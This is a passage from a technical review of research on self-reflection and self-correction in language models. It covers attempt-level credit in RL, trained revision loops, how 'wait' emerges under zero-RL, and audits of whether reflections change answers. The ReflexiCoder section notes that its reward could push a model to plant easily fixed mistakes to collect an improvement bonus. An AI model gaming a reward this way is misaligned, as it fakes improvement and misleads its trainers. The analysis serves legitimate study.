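*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. After a failure, the model reflects and retries. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes its own adaptation of the method, in which a successful retry earns a reward for both the reflection and the new attempt. The model then trains on that attempt without the reflection in its input, so it learns to act as if it had already reflected.

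### How much credit each attempt should get

When a model gets several attempts at a problem, training has to divide the credit between them. If the whole trajectory gets the credit, a success on the second attempt also reinforces the wrong first answer. This gives the right update on average, but adds noise. Scoring each attempt by its own result avoids that noise, but *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) shows that it gives early attempts too much weight if the goal is to succeed by the last attempt.

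With two attempts, let $p_1$ be the chance that the first is right and $p_2$ the chance that the second is right after the first fails. The chance of success within two attempts is

$$J=p_1+(1-p_1)\,p_2$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla J=(1-p_2)\,\nabla p_1+(1-p_1)\,\nabla p_2$$

The factor $1-p_2$ appears because a better first attempt helps only on problems where the second would have failed. Scoring each attempt separately omits this factor and gives $\nabla p_1+(1-p_1)\nabla p_2$. This gradient already includes the correct factor $1-p_1$ because the model makes a second attempt only after failing the first.

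CAL-GRPO (Calibrated Attempt-Level GRPO) restores the missing factor by multiplying each attempt's advantage by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail. With two attempts, the first has weight $1-\hat{p}_2$ and the second has weight 1, where $\hat{p}_2$ is the success rate of the second attempts in the current group.

As an invented example, take a group of 20 exchanges. Ten first answers are right, the other ten lead to a retry, and eight retries succeed. The success rate is 90%, and the weights are 0.2 and 1. Raising either attempt's success rate by 10 points would have these effects:

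| Change | Actual rise in success within two attempts | Value under separate scoring | Value under CAL-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, 50% → 60% | 2 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| Second attempt, 80% → 90% | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Separate scoring makes the first improvement look twice as valuable as the second, although it is worth less than half as much. In practice, CAL-GRPO also rescales the weights to average 1, giving about 0.33 and 1.67 here. This keeps the updates a similar size without changing the relative weights of the attempts.

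The proof that these weights are correct on average assumes that each attempt depends on the problem and the attempt's number, but not on what the model wrote before. This assumption rules out learning from a particular mistake, which correction requires. For real models, the weights are therefore approximate, and their value has to be judged by experiment.

Ildiz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MATH, allowing two attempts per problem and telling the model when its first was wrong. CAL-GRPO had the highest success rate within two attempts, followed by separate scoring and then whole-trajectory credit. Most of its advantage came from better second attempts. Separate scoring put more emphasis on first answers and needed the fewest attempts. The MATH curves come from one training run per method, but CAL-GRPO also led on mazes, where two of the settings used five runs each. Each MATH attempt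 was limited to 512 tokens, so some first attempts may have failed because they were cut off.

CAL-GRPO's advantage depends on the model receiving a failure message after deployment. Without one, the model has no signal for when to make a second attempt. Training that puts less weight on the first answer may then be a poor choice, and separate scoring has the more useful bias.

### Moving the loop into the model

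*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer, reflect and revise in one response. The model writes a program, then a reflection that begins with either "bug detected" or "optimization only", and then a new program. Tests score each program for the reward, but the model never receives the results, even in training.

In one published example, a program has to count the stretches of a list whose values strictly increase after the first is multiplied by 1, the second by 2, the third by 4, and so on. The first version wrongly accepts stretches where neighbouring products are equal. The reflection identifies this error, and the second version changes "<" to "<=" in the line that rejects a stretch. A further reflection suggests a way to make the program faster.

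The trained model was tested both with the prompt that asks for reflection and without it. Without the prompt, it writes a single answer and no reflection:

| Test | Before training | Trained, no reflection | Trained, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| CodeForces | 23.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% |

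On average across the study's seven tests, training added about 9 points without reflection, and turning reflection on added about 1 more. On HumanEval, the gain from reflection was two more correct programs. The last two columns also compare different prompts, not first and second answers. The study doesn't report how often the first program was right when the model reflected, so the net gain, repair rate and break rate are unknown.

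The model wrote exactly one reflection on each of the 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench problems. Its instructions were to write another reflection after every bug it detected and to stop after an optimisation. If it followed them, then on almost every problem it found no bug in its first program, although about 63% of its final BigCodeBench programs failed. Jiang, Shen and colleagues say that training steers later reflections towards style and readability instead of logical errors, which fits this reading.

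They attribute this to a reward that is highest when the first program is right and needs only a brief polish. But under their published formula, with one reflection, the reward is about 2.5 when both programs pass every test and about 3.75 when the first passes none and the second passes all. GRPO applies the advantage to the whole response, so this reward could encourage the model to make mistakes it can easily repair, much like the improvement bonus under whole-trajectory credit. The high scores without reflection suggest that the model can still write good first programs, but they don't show whether it does so when it expects to revise.

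Practice in reflection may still have improved the model's single answers. On three harder benchmarks, ReflexiCoder scored an average of 5.2 points above a version trained with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards. But ReflexiCoder's reward also gave partial credit for passing some of a problem's tests, which could explain part of the difference.

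## How reflection appears when reasoning models are trained

All the methods so far either prompt a model to review its answer or reward it for doing so. Many reasoning models are trained without either. They write one long reasoning trace and are rewarded for the final answer, yet they re-check their work more often as training goes on. Reinforcement learning might create this behavior, or it might strengthen behavior the model had already learned from its training text. Knowing which would help in choosing a model to train and deciding what examples to show it first.

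### What DeepSeek reported

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek announced in January 2025 and described again in *Nature* that September. It was trained with zero-RL, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The developers chose to skip fine-tuning, suspecting that human-written solutions would limit the model, partly because such solutions often leave out checking and reflection.

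*DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and that the traces grew steadily longer. The developers also counted ten words that can signal reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose to between five and seven times its starting level. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

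DeepSeek calls this sudden increase an "aha moment" and illustrates it with a trace from partway through training. While solving $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, the model squares the equation twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, and writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek presents the trace as a sign that a model with the right incentives can develop advanced strategies by itself. The published extract is weak evidence for this, because it ends with the model about to repeat the second squaring.

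The word counts also need careful interpretation because they are raw counts, as Kou, Hou and colleagues note in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), so they rise when traces get longer even if reflection is no more frequent. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 MATH problems and found that the average correct response had grown eightfold, from 621 to 4,965 characters. Length alone could therefore account for a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words, though the two comparisons did not use the same responses.

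Longer responses can't explain the increase in "wait" in the same way, since the word started close to zero. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The use of "wait" surged at about the same time, so the higher limit may have contributed.

### How a reward for the answer can spread re-checking

A short calculation shows why a reward that ignores reflection can still increase it. Suppose that at some point in a trace the model re-checks its work with probability $c$ and otherwise carries straight on. Let $p_1$ be the chance of a right final answer after a re-check and $p_0$ the chance without one. The expected reward is $J=cp_1+(1-c)p_0$. If training adjusts the log-odds of re-checking, $\ell=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, the gradient is

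$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell}=c\,(1-c)\,(p_1-p_0)$$

Re-checking therefore becomes more common whenever it raises accuracy. If a re-check never affects the outcome, $p_1=p_0$ and training does not change its frequency on average, although sampling noise can still move it either way. If re-checking makes traces run into the length limit, where they get no reward, $p_1$ can fall below $p_0$, and training will then remove the re-checking.

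The factor $c$ quantifies the earlier point that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces. Suppose re-checking raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. The gradient is 0.025 if the model re-checks in half of its traces, but 25,000 times smaller if it re-checks in one of every 100,000.

Kou and colleagues point out that all the tokens in a trace share one advantage, so training strengthens the word "wait" along with any useful re-check that follows it, whether or not an error came before it. The model could therefore learn to write "wait" more often after correct steps as well as wrong ones.

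Traces can also lengthen for a reason that has nothing to do with reflection. GRPO, as usually written, divides each response's contribution to the update by its length. Take two wrong answers that both have an advantage of −0.58. In a 500-token answer, each token receives about −0.0012. In a 2,000-token answer, it receives about −0.0003. Training thus discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. (Among right answers the same division favours the short ones.)

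Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method. Responses lengthened in both runs as the reward rose, but with ordinary GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward began to level off, and wrong answers ended up much longer than with Dr. GRPO. Five widely used PPO implementations also divided by length. It is unclear whether the bias affected R1-Zero, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not show a division by length.

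### Reflection before reinforcement learning

If training mostly spreads existing habits, base models should already show some reflection. To test this, Liu, Chen and colleagues sampled responses to the 500 MATH problems from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. They identified reflection by combining a keyword search with another language model's classification, since each method alone produced false positives. The base model already wrote a fair number of reflective passages. In one, on Pascal's triangle, it stops and writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

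Nearly all the other base models tested reflected too, including the Qwen2.5 models behind most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero. The wording differed by model family. Qwen2.5 often used "double-check" and "re-evaluate", while Llama tended to use "think again". R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but on nearly half of the questions examined, its responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

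An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the habit of reflection came from the base model's pretraining data, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and so "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had not added these answers deliberately, but R1-Zero still started from a base model trained on some of other models' reasoning.

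In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI traced the ability back through pretraining. They used 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved throughout pretraining. They took problems with correct worked solutions and planted small errors in the solutions that led to a wrong answer. Then they added "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue.

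In 231 of the 240 combinations of six datasets and the checkpoints tested on them, the checkpoint recovered the right answer at least once. This is weak evidence, because each dataset contained at least 605 planted problems and a single success was enough to count. Better evidence is that accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76.

The results were weaker when the wrong reasoning was the model's own. Checkpoints recovered at least once in 154 of 240 combinations, and the correlation between accuracy and computation averaged only about 0.36. These problems were harder, since every checkpoint of a given size had failed them. Even so, the models acknowledged errors more often as pretraining went on, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.88, which suggests they learned to acknowledge errors before they learned to correct them.

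The team also tested how much the word itself contributed. On a set of grade-school problems, they compared "Wait," with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy after "Wait," closely followed

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e)\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

where $e$ is the share of responses that explicitly acknowledge an error, $\text{acc}_{\text{mistake}}$ is accuracy after the full admission, and $\text{acc}_{\text{none}}$ is the share of problems solved with no added text and no acknowledgement. As an invented example, if the model acknowledges an error 40% of the time and the two accuracies are 60% and 20%, the formula gives 36%. "Wait," therefore seems to help by making the model more likely to acknowledge an error. When the model doesn't, the word adds little.

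All the solutions in this test were incorrect, so a model that flagged every solution as wrong would do well. The test measures something like a repair rate but has no equivalent of the break rate. It also supplies the word that starts the re-check, which a model would otherwise have to generate itself.

### Why some base models gain more from training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked whether these early habits affect what a model learns later. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on Countdown, the number puzzle that Bensal and colleagues also used. Both models started with low scores and received the same 250 steps of PPO training. Qwen's score rose to about 60% and Llama's to about 30%.

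Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' text: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's accuracy rose as checking and backtracking became more frequent. Later in the run, it stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found a solution.

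A difference between two model families could have many causes, so the team fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours. They call this step priming. When they then repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples had included all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking, while the other two declined.

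Priming Llama with empty reasoning, or with placeholder tokens as long as the real traces, left its accuracy at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help. Traces that showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so the examples evidently helped by demonstrating how to search.

Because these examples all came from Countdown, the team also tried more general text. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they contained the four behaviours. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both groups in the same question-and-answer format, 8.3 million tokens each. The team then trained Llama on one group or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama reached about Qwen's level with the text rich in these behaviours, but the text without them helped little. Since both groups were mathematical, better knowledge of mathematics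 is unlikely to explain the difference.

All of this evidence comes from one puzzle and small models. But it supports a causal claim that a comparison of base models could not, and it agrees with the calculation above. Llama learned to use backtracking well through reinforcement learning once it backtracked often enough to be rewarded for it.

### Where "wait" comes from

In October 2026 Kou and colleagues tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. The word is convenient because it is easy to count, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning models often use it, as they do "alternatively", when they begin to reconsider. Kou and colleagues sampled answers to MATH-500 problems from 120 models and measured how often the word appeared per 1,000 tokens. They treated it as absent if the rate was below 0.05, or one use in 20,000 tokens.

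Eighteen zero-RL runs started from base models that did not use the word. The runs covered nine Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed absent in 17 of the 18 runs. In the other run, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote it four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. In the team's own runs, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place either.

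| Model and training stage | Accuracy, before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, zero-RL (the exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
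| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B, zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taught "Wait," and then trained with GRPO | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

The accuracy gains overstate how much the models' reasoning improved. Qwen2.5-32B starts at 10.8% in one row and 35.8% in another because the prompts differ. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 69.0% on the same benchmark when given the question without a template, compared with the 16.9% in the table. Much of that model's gain from reinforcement learning may have come from undoing the harm of an unsuitable prompt. This weakens the claim that models learned to reason much better without using "wait", but not the finding that training failed to introduce the word.

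The exception is General-Reasoner, a zero-RL model built on Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the word appeared about once every 3,400 tokens, usually at the start of a genuine correction such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." It remained common under different sampling settings. The word stayed below the threshold when the same recipe was applied to Qwen3-14B. It also stayed below the threshold when a different recipe was applied to Qwen3-4B, apart from a brief rise partway through training. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was already latent in Qwen3-4B, whose pretraining included a raised share of reasoning and synthetic data. Nobody outside Qwen3-4B's developer can check whether that data contained reasoning traces.

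In the other training histories, models began writing the word when they were trained on reasoning traces. Of 14 models fine-tuned on such traces from base models that did not write the word, 13 came to write it at least once every 2,000 tokens. The other tended to write "but" and "perhaps" instead. OLMo-3 began writing the word during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses selected data, which in this case included reasoning traces.

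Whether reinforcement learning made "wait" more frequent depended on the training recipe. The published zero-RL recipes for OLMo-3 and MiMo both increased its frequency, and both base models already used the word. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO, without a KL penalty. After 400 steps, "wait" was 0.81 times as frequent as at the start, compared with 1.58 times under the published recipe. Adding a small KL penalty gave an ambiguous result, and the experiments don't show which other difference between the recipes is responsible.

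For the last row of the table, the team first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,". Training with their GRPO recipe then removed the word completely. It also disappeared completely when the team raised the response limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192. They had reason to test the limit, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached 3,072 tokens and received no reward.

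This seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning strengthened what the examples had taught, but differences between the examples may explain it. Claude's traces contained real backtracking, which helps to solve Countdown. In Kou and colleagues' traces, "Wait," was a way of opening a sentence, and the team could replace it with "Next," or delete it and still have usable traces. Training does little to reinforce a word that contributes little to accuracy. No experiment has compared the two kinds of examples on the same model and task.

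### Testing the word with planted errors

Kou and colleagues tested whether a model had become better at noticing errors, which a rising word count doesn't show. They gave the model the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with a single planted arithmetic error. They then let it continue and recorded whether a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. Unlike the pretraining experiment, this test can penalise a model that doubts everything.

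The share of flawed openings followed by such a word is the hit rate, and the share of correct openings followed by one is the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity combines them as

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that doubts flawed and correct steps equally often has a $d'$ of zero, however often it doubts.

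During OLMo-3's zero-RL training, $d'$ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and the false-alarm rate rose from 34.7% to 37.8%. These figures imply that the hit rate rose from about 57% to about 78%, so the model became considerably better at reacting to planted errors and slightly more likely to react when there was none. The result contradicts the team's prediction, made before the experiment, that the words would lose their connection with errors as they became more common.

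For "wait" alone, hits rose from 47.1% to 73.7% and false alarms from 19.9% to 25.4%. The word is still an unreliable sign of a mistake. If one step in ten were wrong, the share of its uses that follow an error would be about 21% before training and 24% after. On one problem that the model solved both before and after training, it used "wait" 10 times before and 36 times after. In some of the 36, it only restated a correct value, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

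This is the best evidence here that zero-RL can improve error detection and not just the vocabulary of reflection. But it comes from a single training run, and two OLMo-3 models that were fine-tuned first showed no comparable improvement. Sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in one and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the other. The test also measures only whether the model reacts to an error, not whether it goes on to fix it, and planted arithmetic slips are easier to notice than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

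A more basic limit of counting "wait" is that models can re-examine their work without using the word. Qwen2.5 models that never write "wait" may still "double-check", and Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model kept trying alternatives after it had stopped commenting on them. The 17 runs therefore show that reinforcement learning seldom introduces this word, but the models may have learned to re-examine their work anyway.

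Asking a language model to identify the behaviour directly isn't a reliable alternative. On 60 sentences from OLMo-3, one such judge's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9% during training, while human experts' labels showed a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. Gandhi and colleagues used a different judge, so this doesn't overturn their counts, but their accuracy scores are firmer evidence because they don't depend on a judge.

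Kou and colleagues' runs also cover only mathematics in English, and their largest model has 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero is about 20 times larger. Kou and colleagues mention a 2026 report of self-verification emerging under zero-RL in a model with a trillion parameters, but that report doesn't include how often the base model used the word.

### Choosing a base model and warm-start data

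A sensible first step is to measure how often the base model re-checks its work before any reinforcement learning, using the prompt that works best for it and counting the words its model family uses when re-checking. Sampling settings should stay fixed across comparisons, since the final OLMo-3 zero-RL model wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, where 29% of its responses reached the length limit. Tests that start the model from partial solutions, some with planted errors and some correct, give a better idea of whether "wait" helps it correct mistakes.

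Many recent base models probably already reflect before any reinforcement learning. The four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested each wrote "wait" between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens. If such a model reflects more after training, that is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can create reflection.

If the base model rarely re-checks its work, a warm start (a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning) can teach it to. Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest choosing examples for the quality of the search they display, even if fewer of their answers are correct. If the examples merely add "Wait," to solutions that don't need it, the habit is unlikely to last. The base model also has to know enough about the subject. When Liu, Chen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Llama 3.2 3B, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from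 3.3% to only 6.8%. After further pretraining on mathematical text, the same procedure raised the average from 6.0% to 14.8%, and after additional training on questions with answers, from 0.1% to 20.7%.

A warm start doesn't guarantee better reasoning than zero-RL. To train the full DeepSeek-R1, the developers first fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The fine-tuned model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, and a first round of reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%, still slightly below R1-Zero's 77.9%. The examples did make the model much better at following instructions, with a score of 71.7% on one test after fine-tuning, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero.

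Developers can also train checking directly instead of waiting for it to spread, as the 2026 technical report on LongCat-Flash-Thinking describes.

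## Checking what reflection changes in the final answer

A model can write "wait" dozens of times without changing its answer. To measure what reflection achieves, researchers can find each place in a trace where the model reaches an answer, then check whether the next answer is better. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight reasoning models.

### How the audit works

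Kang and colleagues number the lines of a trace and give it, with the problem, to another language model, gpt-oss-120b, which serves as an extractor. It lists every line that contains a candidate answer, either stated outright or one trivial step away. For example, if the problem asks for the last three digits of N and a line gives N = 7000456, the extractor records 456. It doesn't solve the problem or judge the answer. A separate program checks each candidate against the answer key.

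Everything after the first candidate answer counts as reflection, and each stretch of text between two consecutive candidates is one reflection. A reflection is "confirmatory" if it keeps the same answer, right or wrong, and "corrective" if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. It can also replace a wrong answer with a different wrong one, or a right answer with a wrong one.

Suppose the right answer is 15 and the candidates in a trace are 12, 15, 15 and 15. The model has repaired its only mistake, but only one of its three reflections is corrective, and each further confirmation would lower that share. Traces that start with a right answer also lower the overall share, because they have nothing to repair. So the share of corrective reflections can be tiny even when the repair rate is high.

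The accuracies of the first candidate and the final answer give a better idea of the repair rate. With $a$ for first-candidate accuracy and $\Delta$ for the net gain,

$$\text{repair rate} \ge \frac{\Delta}{1-a}$$

because any right answers that the model broke must have been offset by extra repairs.

Four people checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted 94% of them. This tests whether the extractor lists false candidates, but not whether it misses real ones. The first candidate appeared at similar positions across two extractor models with two prompts each.

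### Eight models on five benchmarks

The models had 7 to 685 billion parameters, and each wrote 3,427 traces. These covered the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions (30 problems each, 32 traces per problem), the AMC competition (83 problems, four traces each), OlympiadBench (675 problems) and MATH500.

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and the corrective share was mostly below 2%. Text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised its average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The token counts in the paper's appendix give a somewhat lower range for the token share, 15% to 41%. Models reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 6.9 candidates per trace on MATH500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025.

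Kang and colleagues also trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first candidate and make it give a final answer. The last column here is the lower bound on the repair rate, calculated from the published accuracies:

| Qwen3-8B | First candidate | Stopped at first candidate | Full trace | Repair rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 65.0% | 70.8% | 9% |
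| AMC | 91.6% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 14% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 76.9% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 97.4% | 67% |

On MATH500 the model seems to repair at least two thirds of its wrong first candidates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reflection does almost nothing. But some of these repairs may only be changes of format. AIME answers are whole numbers, while MATH500 and OlympiadBench also have fractions and algebraic expressions, which a marking program can reject if the model hasn't yet put them in the required form. On those two benchmarks, when the model was stopped at its first candidate and told to answer, it scored higher than the first candidate had. That fits the format explanation, though the detector may also have missed some first candidates and let the model continue to a better one. False candidates from the extractor could also inflate the repair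 rate, since only 7.8% of first candidates on MATH500 were wrong.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found direct evidence of format changes when they examined what two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, did after giving an initial answer to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to the formatting. QwQ corrected none and made three right answers wrong.

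Stopping early had the opposite effect on the AIME problems. On AIME 2025, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 5.8 points, twice the 2.9-point gap between its first and final answers. The detector receives only the question and one sentence at a time, so it may sometimes classify an intermediate value as an answer and stop the model too soon. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because there are only 30 problems.

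Across the five benchmarks, stopping at the first candidate answer saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Kang and colleagues then trained another small model to predict from the question alone whether reflection would help. Allowing up to three candidates on problems where it predicted a benefit reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%. On AIME 2025, accuracy still fell by 5.0 points. Reflection after a first answer rarely helps, but the few points of accuracy it adds on hard problems may justify the extra tokens.

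### What training changes

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one. The gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first answer rather than later reflections.

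The first half of that conclusion follows from the figures, but the second is less certain. In an invented example, first-candidate accuracy rises from 60% to 67.7% and reflection's contribution rises from 3.0 to 3.1 points. The net gain then rises from 7.5% to 9.6% of the wrong first candidates, so reflection has become slightly better at fixing the remaining errors. Those errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of a DeepSeek model's, and proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors.

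The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers to test how reflection in the training data affects a model. All the traces reached the right answer, and each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the datasets with longer traces covered fewer problems. With traces from Qwen3-8B, stopping at six candidates instead of one raised average accuracy by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, and a larger share of it, 1.15 points, came from reflection.

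Longer traces therefore helped mainly by teaching the models to solve problems, perhaps because rechecking an answer often shows another way to reach it. However, the team had selected traces that stated the right answer more than six times, so most of the reflections in them confirmed an earlier answer. A separate experiment tested corrections directly.

For about 6,000 problems, the team collected one trace that corrected a wrong candidate and another whose candidates were all right. They then varied the share of problems for which the models trained on the correcting trace:

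| Share of correcting traces | Llama 3.1 8B, chance of repair | Qwen2.5-7B, chance of repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

(The chance of repair is the probability that the candidate after a wrong one is right.)

Training on more corrections did not make the models better at correcting. Final accuracy also showed no trend, varying by no more than 1.7 points. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' experiments on supervised training. The cause may be the same, since the mistakes in the examples came from Qwen3-8B rather than from the models being trained.

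### Corrections before the first answer

The audit misses any mistake that the model fixes before it reaches its first candidate answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before that answer and 3,705 after it. If the model made an algebra mistake early on and corrected it a few lines later, the audit would record only a correct first answer. The "first try" in the paper's title can therefore include a lot of self-correction.

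Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), offer some evidence that models correct more errors during the first solution than during later ones. They took Qwen3-8B traces with an error in the first fifth and inserted a prompt telling the model that something was wrong. When the prompt came during the first solution, the model truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases, changed the wording but kept the faulty reasoning in 32.4%, and refused to correct anything in 0.5%. When the prompt came during later solutions, true corrections fell to about 5%.

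The prompt is outside help, so 67.1% is not a rate of intrinsic self-correction. All the errors came early, so prompts in later solutions were also further from the mistake, which may explain part of the fall. The team found that without such prompts, the model reflected less often and less thoroughly in its last solution than in its first.

They also explain why a late correction may not last. They linked each error to the earlier one that caused it, forming a tree. When they corrected an error but not its cause, the cause led to another error within 15 decoding steps in 84% of cases. Correcting the original error instead reduced the number of errors in the tree by 58%. A check that fixes a wrong sum but not the misread condition behind it is therefore likely to fail.

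They claim more broadly that later solutions do more harm than good. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, they report that 15.5% of cases went from right to wrong and 5.4% from wrong to right. These percentages leave out every trace that was right both times, which makes the damage look larger than it is. If 600 of 1,000 traces were right both times, 62 of the other 400 would go from right to wrong, or about 9% of the 662 that were right at first.

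That would still be a net loss of about 4 points, whereas Kang and colleagues measured a gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same benchmark. The two studies divide traces differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. But another experiment in *FoE* suggests that later solutions do little net harm. The team repeatedly interrupted the model, sampled answers under four different prompts, and stopped the trace once the answers agreed. Cutting off the later text this way saved about 45% of Qwen3-8B's tokens on AIME 2025, and it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points across seven models and five benchmarks.

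The AIME figures need some caution. Three runs on 30 problems give 90 answers, so the smallest possible change in the average is 1.1 points. Changes of 0.1 or 0.2 points can't come from the three-run average the paper describes.

### Changes of strategy anywhere in the trace

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined whole traces, including the part before any answer. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO, then had GPT-4o identify traces in which the model abandoned one strategy for another. More than a million traces covered MATH-500, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle.

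Only 6.31% of traces contained such a shift. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and those without one 16.44%. Much of that gap comes from combining the three tasks. Rush Hour accounted for about 83% of the traces with shifts, and the model solved almost none of its puzzles. The separate results are less uniform:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift |
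|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

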